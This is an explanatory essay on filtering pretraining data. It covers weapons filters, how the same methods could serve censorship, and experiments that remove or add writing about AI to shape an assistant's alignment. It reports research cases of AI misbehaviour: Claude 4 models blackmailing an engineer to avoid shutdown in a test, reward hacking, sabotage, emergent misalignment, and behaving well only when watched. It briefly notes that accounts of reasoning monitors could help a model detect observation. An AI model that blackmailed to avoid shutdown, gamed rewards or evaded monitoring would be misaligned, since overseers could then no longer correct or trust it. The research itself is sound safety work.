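Filtering may also affect knowledge and attitudes differently. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise facts, which come from few documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. If so, low scores on weapons questions are weak evidence about whether filtering has changed a model's general tone towards science or disease.

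The released models would allow a more direct test, since some differ only in how the team filtered their data. Researchers could give each model the same neutral opening about an outbreak and compare the continuations. The team withheld the removed text as a precaution, so outsiders would have to rebuild the filter to trace any difference to particular documents. Tice and colleagues have already used a checkpoint from the project as a baseline for their work on writing about AI.

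### The same tools in a censor's hands

A method that removes weapons knowledge can also remove politically inconvenient knowledge. *Position* argues that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building censorship tools, because their methods work regardless of who chooses the target. The medical experiment supports the technical part of this argument, since it removed a useful subject with the same kind of classifier a developer would use to remove a dangerous one.

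A censor who filters pretraining data needs access to the whole training pipeline and enough computing power to train a model from scratch, whereas a company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions at once. But filtering has a deeper effect, because a model has no information about an event missing from its pretraining data unless later training or a user's prompt supplies it.

As evidence that such filtering already happens, *Position* cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords. It also describes a "mainstream values corpus" developed by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

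Censorship can affect models whose developers never intended it. *Position* cites research showing that Western models censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, and attributes this to the Chinese government's influence on the available text. An audit that starts from the collected pages would miss text that censors had already removed from the web, just as it would miss websites that block crawlers.

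The paper also considers the objection that the danger is exaggerated because governments can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones, and laws in democracies limit manipulation by states and companies. It argues that such laws work only where states are willing and able to enforce them, and that free-speech protections in the United States may even cover companies that slant their own models.

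The paper opposes stopping alignment research because models without safeguards could help criminals and have already been linked to suicides. Others might conclude that the research should stop, partly because adults should be free to decide what they read. The paper instead recommends competition between models, public education, benchmarks for suppressed information, and disclosure of training data and methods, at least to independent auditors.

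Disclosing removal rates for each subject would also help to expose accidental losses. The biology filter removed ordinary news about Covid by mistake, and a government that wanted to hide its handling of an epidemic might remove the same articles on purpose. The rates would reveal the loss in both cases, but not whether anyone intended it.

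## Training runs that remove or add writing about AI

Some researchers want to filter out writing about AI in the hope of changing how a model behaves, whereas developers filter out weapons knowledge to limit what a model can help people do. These researchers worry that a model trained on text about misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against the wishes of the people who build or use them, will act the same way when it takes the role of an AI assistant. Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in March 2025. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a survey of work on the idea, he proposed filtering such text out and giving more weight to text about AI systems that behave well.

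### How a model might come to play the part

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could happen. To predict a novel or a forum thread well, a model has to keep track of what each character or writer wants and how they tend to act, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. The model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it may draw on the AI characters in its pretraining data, many of whom are villains, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

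Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with words about not revealing a secret goal. Claude continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that answer, so the idea probably came from the pretraining data. But the researchers had introduced the idea of a secret goal, so the example does not show that Claude would pursue one.

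Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains, but the model makes the testable prediction that changing how a corpus portrays AI should change how the assistant behaves.

### The main experiment

Tice and colleagues tested this prediction with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, at a cost of about $35,000 per model. The four main versions differed in their treatment of AI discourse:

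- The unfiltered model trained on all the text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. The team filled the gap by resampling documents that had passed the filter.
- The misalignment-upsampled model trained on all the text plus synthetic documents about AI systems choosing harmful actions, which made up about 1% of its tokens.
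- The alignment-upsampled model trained on all the text plus a similar amount of synthetic text about AI systems choosing well.

To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals their developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more power or protection from shutdown.

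Claude based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the first group, with more than 2,700 documents of each kind per scenario on average. They included research papers, news reports, lectures and science fiction. The textbook scenarios tested whether the effects carried over to questions without matching documents.

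The table shows the misalignment rate before post-training. It also includes versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining or only in a short extra stage afterwards.

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
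| Misaligned AI added in the extra stage only | 74% | 68% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% |
| Aligned AI added in the extra stage only | 1% | 1% |

Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the unfiltered model only slightly preferred the aligned action, and the model that received misaligned documents throughout training had essentially no preference. Only the two models that received those documents late in training clearly preferred the misaligned action. Filtering moved the rate away from 50%, so the filtered model did not simply resort to guessing for lack of knowledge about AI.

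Adding aligned documents had a much larger effect than filtering. This is consistent with text in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice being rare, as it probably is, since a small addition can then outweigh what was already there. If such text made up 0.1% of the original corpus, or 500 million tokens, the 5 billion tokens added in pretraining would be ten times as much, while every other theme's share would shrink by only about 1%.

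The size of the effect also depends on how closely the documents match the test. Each aligned document describes a situation like one in the article scenarios, along with the better choice. The textbook scenarios are a fairer test, but the same model wrote them and they cover many of the same risks.

Total exposure does not explain the results either. The model given misaligned documents throughout training received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, eleven times as many as the model given them only in midtraining, yet it had a lower misalignment rate. Its rate fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this. They trained one model per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs.

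### What the blocklist removed

The blocklist has 685 terms. Some are enough on their own to remove a document, including "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" and "transformer", the name of the design behind most language models. Others count only in pairs. The filter removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous", even if the two words are pages apart. Most of the removed documents matched a pair.

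Many of these documents probably had nothing to do with AI. The most frequent triggers included "agents" with "risk", "MI" with "risk", and "transformers", which is also a word for electrical equipment. "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence, but doctors use it to mean a heart attack, so the filter may have removed medical pages about heart attack risk. Tice and colleagues found that the removed text was mainly about science, software, biology, ecology, the military and government.

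They accepted these mistakes because they wanted to catch almost every negative portrayal of AI. They designed the blocklist to flag all 230 documents in a labelled set that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. Using the same documents to design and test a blocklist makes it look more complete than it is. The team had also found many of the documents by searching for science-fiction terms, so a story that calls its murderous computer only by an invented name could get past the blocklist and also be absent from the test documents.

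#### Which portrayals survived

The pair rule should remove hostile portrayals more often than friendly ones. It removes a story about a robot that kills people, but it can keep a children's story about a helpful robot if the story contains no negative words. The remaining text about AI may therefore be friendlier than the original. In the earlier invented example, the filter missed much of the hostile fiction, so the remaining text was more hostile instead.

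The filtered model may have behaved better because it was trained on less text about AI, because the remaining text portrayed AI more favourably, or both. The published results are not enough to tell which. Tice and colleagues report how many labelled documents they wanted the blocklist to catch, the most common triggers and a few examples of removed text, but they did not audit how the remaining documents portray AI.

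The rest of the corpus changed less. An untouched theme gained at most about 10% in share and exposure, and repeating the surviving text about 1.1 times should do little harm. Neither change looks large enough to explain a drop of 14 percentage points.

The loss of so much unrelated text is harder to rule out as a cause. Tice and colleagues did not train a control model to test this, using a corpus that had lost a random 9.3% of its documents and been refilled in the same way. A better control would remove documents that resemble the blocked ones in topic and length but do not mention AI. Their further experiments on filtering all combined it with the aligned documents.

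#### Other reasons for caution

Part of the gap may come from the unfiltered model's tendency to choose multiple-choice options by their position, which was the strongest of any version. A model that always picked the first option would score 50%, because the test puts the misaligned action first half of the time. If the unfiltered model chose a fifth of its answers by position and the filtered model chose none that way, this tendency would account for about four of the 14 points.

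On a personality questionnaire, the filtered model chose answers that suggested manipulativeness, narcissism or psychopathy more often than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues think its answers moved closer to random choice because it had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave. On the main test, random choice would have raised its misalignment rate, so this lack of knowledge alone cannot explain both results.

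### After post-training

All the models then received the same post-training on about 2.15 million example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the misalignment rate on the article scenarios. The last column gives the rate when the model was prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining text | No role in prompt | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
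|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI throughout | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI in midtraining only | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI in the extra stage only | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned AI throughout | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned AI in midtraining only | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned AI in the extra stage only | 15% | 9% |
| Filtered, aligned AI throughout | 16% | 7% |
| Filtered, aligned AI in midtraining only | 20% | 13% |
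| Filtered, aligned AI in the extra stage only | 12% | 12% |

When the prompt gave the model no role, post-training shrank the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to four. It lowered the unfiltered model's rate and left the filtered model's almost unchanged. More of the advantage from the aligned documents remained after post-training.

The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues found when they trained models on toxic forum posts. This would not explain why the models trained on those documents late remained much more misaligned than the unfiltered model after identical post-training.

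Adding descriptions of malign AI late in training made the finished assistant more malign, whereas including them throughout training made it less malign by the same measure. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that more such descriptions in pretraining produce a more malign assistant, but only the results from the late additions support that claim.

The post-training was a weak test of how long the effects would last in a commercial model. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. It also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The standard seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which never saw the aligned documents, scored 15% when the prompt gave it no role. That is close to the best score among the models that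 did see them, so other differences in training can matter just as much.

#### What the added text cost

The unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven ability tests, and the filtered one averaged 48%. Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the average to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%. The largest drops were on PIQA, a test of common sense about objects (from 66% to 55%), and on a set of easy science questions (from 85% to 74%).

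These drops look more like variation between training runs than an effect of what the documents said about AI, because the scores changed unevenly. Adding misaligned documents throughout training lowered the PIQA score to 54%. Combining aligned documents with filtering left the PIQA score at 66%, the same as the unfiltered model's, but the mathematics score fell from 35% to 24%.

#### What further training can undo

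Developers and customers often train a finished model further. After further training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, the models' misalignment rates stayed close to their levels after post-training. In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, by contrast, further training on mathematics brought back the gap between models pretrained on safer data and those pretrained on less safe data.

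Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four models became broadly misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment, and no pretraining corpus consistently protected against it.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also studied emergent misalignment, using small models in an artificial world. Each task had two variants, the second of which stood in for misaligned behaviour. The researchers varied the second variant's share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. This had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task, but for a hard task, the spread, adjusted for the strength of the original change, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Pretraining proportions may therefore affect some kinds of emergent misalignment, although results from such tasks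 may well not carry over to real assistants.

### Stories that Anthropic added later

Anthropic has tried to improve its models' expectations about AI by adding text late in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fictional test in which a model learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail the engineer.

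Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not cover models acting on their own with tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to act as it predicted an AI character would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

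The team then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. None of the stories were aimed at the blackmail test. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described the AI's reasons and showed it setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations.

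The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmful behaviour. This is stronger evidence of persistence than the results from Tice and colleagues, whose models had no reinforcement learning. However, the result comes from a smaller class of Claude model, and the team warns that the documents cannot replace good rewards later in training.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its bad expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by removing science fiction from a corpus. In their first test of the stories, they compared a model trained on them with one that skipped that stage of training. Training another comparison model on the same amount of fiction without AI characters would have shown whether the portrayal of AI caused the improvement.

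Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of fiction, and both performed far worse than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The first was 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The second was 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token. They hoped a model could later take on that being's identity instead of an AI's.

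Tice and colleagues suggest that novels are mostly plot and scenery, and that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes ones. Anthropic's stories included more about why the AI acted as it did, and its models were more capable. The two teams also used different tests, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The amount of friendly fiction in a corpus evidently does not predict its effect well.

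### Who fills the gap

A model trained on almost no text about AI still has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and it may base that prediction on human characters. Marks and colleagues cite research that found the Assistant close to helpful human professionals in models' internal representations, a pattern that existed even before post-training. Minder and colleagues describe the assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers' personas, which could include values that nobody chose.

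*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that human characters can influence an assistant directly. The researchers fine-tuned models on stories of 500 to 1,000 words in which one person helps another. In some stories, the helper became harmful after an insult. The fine-tuned assistant also became harmful when users insulted it, even though the stories contained no AI.

The main experiments presented the stories in chat format and trained the model only on the assistant's message, which probably linked the helper to the assistant more closely than pretraining would. Even so, the result suggests that filtering out AI discourse could have an unintended effect. Stories about resentful servants or disloyal employees would make up only slightly more of the whole corpus, but they could make up much more of the text from which a model learns how a helper behaves, because the AI characters would be gone.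 The experiment by Tice and colleagues did not test this. One test would be to compare how filtered and unfiltered models continue stories about human servants and about AI assistants.

### The dispute over filtering

Opponents of filtering point out that writing about AI also explains which AI actions people consider wrong, and why. This could matter during reinforcement learning, when models sometimes discover reward hacks, ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. A model trained without text about reward hacking may be less likely to try it. But if it finds a hack anyway and is rewarded, it has less context for understanding what happened and may learn worse lessons about how it should behave.

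*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that supports part of this argument. Models that learned to hack rewards became misaligned in other ways too. When researchers added documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the wider misalignment disappeared. What a model has read about an action can therefore change what it learns from taking that action. But the researchers only added text, so the experiment does not show that filtering would make matters worse.

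A model with no knowledge of misalignment would also give poor advice to researchers, who increasingly use models to study AI safety, and to policymakers, who may ask models about the risks of advanced AI.

Tice and colleagues do not recommend filtering out AI discourse in general, because they think the small extra benefit does not justify the effort or the risk of losing useful text. They make an exception for especially harmful material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. For the rest, they suggest adding positive examples and putting descriptions of misaligned AI into context.

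Supporters of filtering want developers to remove or downweight hostile portrayals of AI and add millions of stories in which AI systems help and protect people. They argue that this costs little compared with pretraining, and that even a small reduction in risk is worth having. The results so far give little support to filtering. Among models trained on aligned documents, filtering reduced the misalignment rate before post-training from 9% to 4% in one comparison. After post-training, its effect ranged from a reduction of about four percentage points to an increase of three, depending on the prompt and on when the documents were added.

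Targeted removal would need a way to find the documents that cause harm. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI read datasets and predict which alignment failures training on them would cause. Its predictions were well above chance across 17 models and 32 datasets, but the team considers them too unreliable to guide data selection yet. The datasets were also for fine-tuning, which uses far less text than pretraining.

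#### Whether post-training swamps the effect

Some alignment researchers doubt that writing about AI in the pretraining data matters much, because post-training shapes a model's behaviour strongly. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to adopt a good or a bad persona, and extra writing about misaligned AI makes the bad one four times as likely as the good one. If post-training then multiplies the odds in favour of the good one by a million, the effect of the extra writing is negligible.

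The reply is that post-training can separate only personas that behave differently during training. An honest assistant and one that acts honestly only under observation may give the same answers and receive the same rewards. Post-training would then leave their relative probability unchanged, and which was more likely would still depend on the corpus. The argument is coherent, but the two-choice scenarios cannot test it because they record what a model says it would do, not what it does when it believes nobody is watching.

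Post-training removed most of the difference that filtering had made, but it left large differences between models trained on text about aligned AI late in training and those trained on text about misaligned AI at that stage. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a suggestion by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may become far worse once models start to see themselves as superhuman AI, because the corpus appears to portray such systems much more negatively.

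#### What a filtered model could hide

A corpus full of AI villains may make faults in training easier to notice. If a model strongly associates misbehaving AI with villainy, a small fault in its training can make it misbehave in many obvious ways, so developers can tell that something has gone wrong. A model with a friendlier idea of AI might learn the same fault without showing any other symptoms. The fine-tuning results from Tice and colleagues offer some reassurance that filtering doesn't remove this warning sign, since a model trained on filtered data still became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice.

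Other critics think that filtering addresses the wrong danger. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable system could seek power without ever having read about an AI that did. If a filtered model still sought power, imitation would be a less likely explanation, but only if an audit had confirmed that its training data contained no stories about power-hungry AIs or people.
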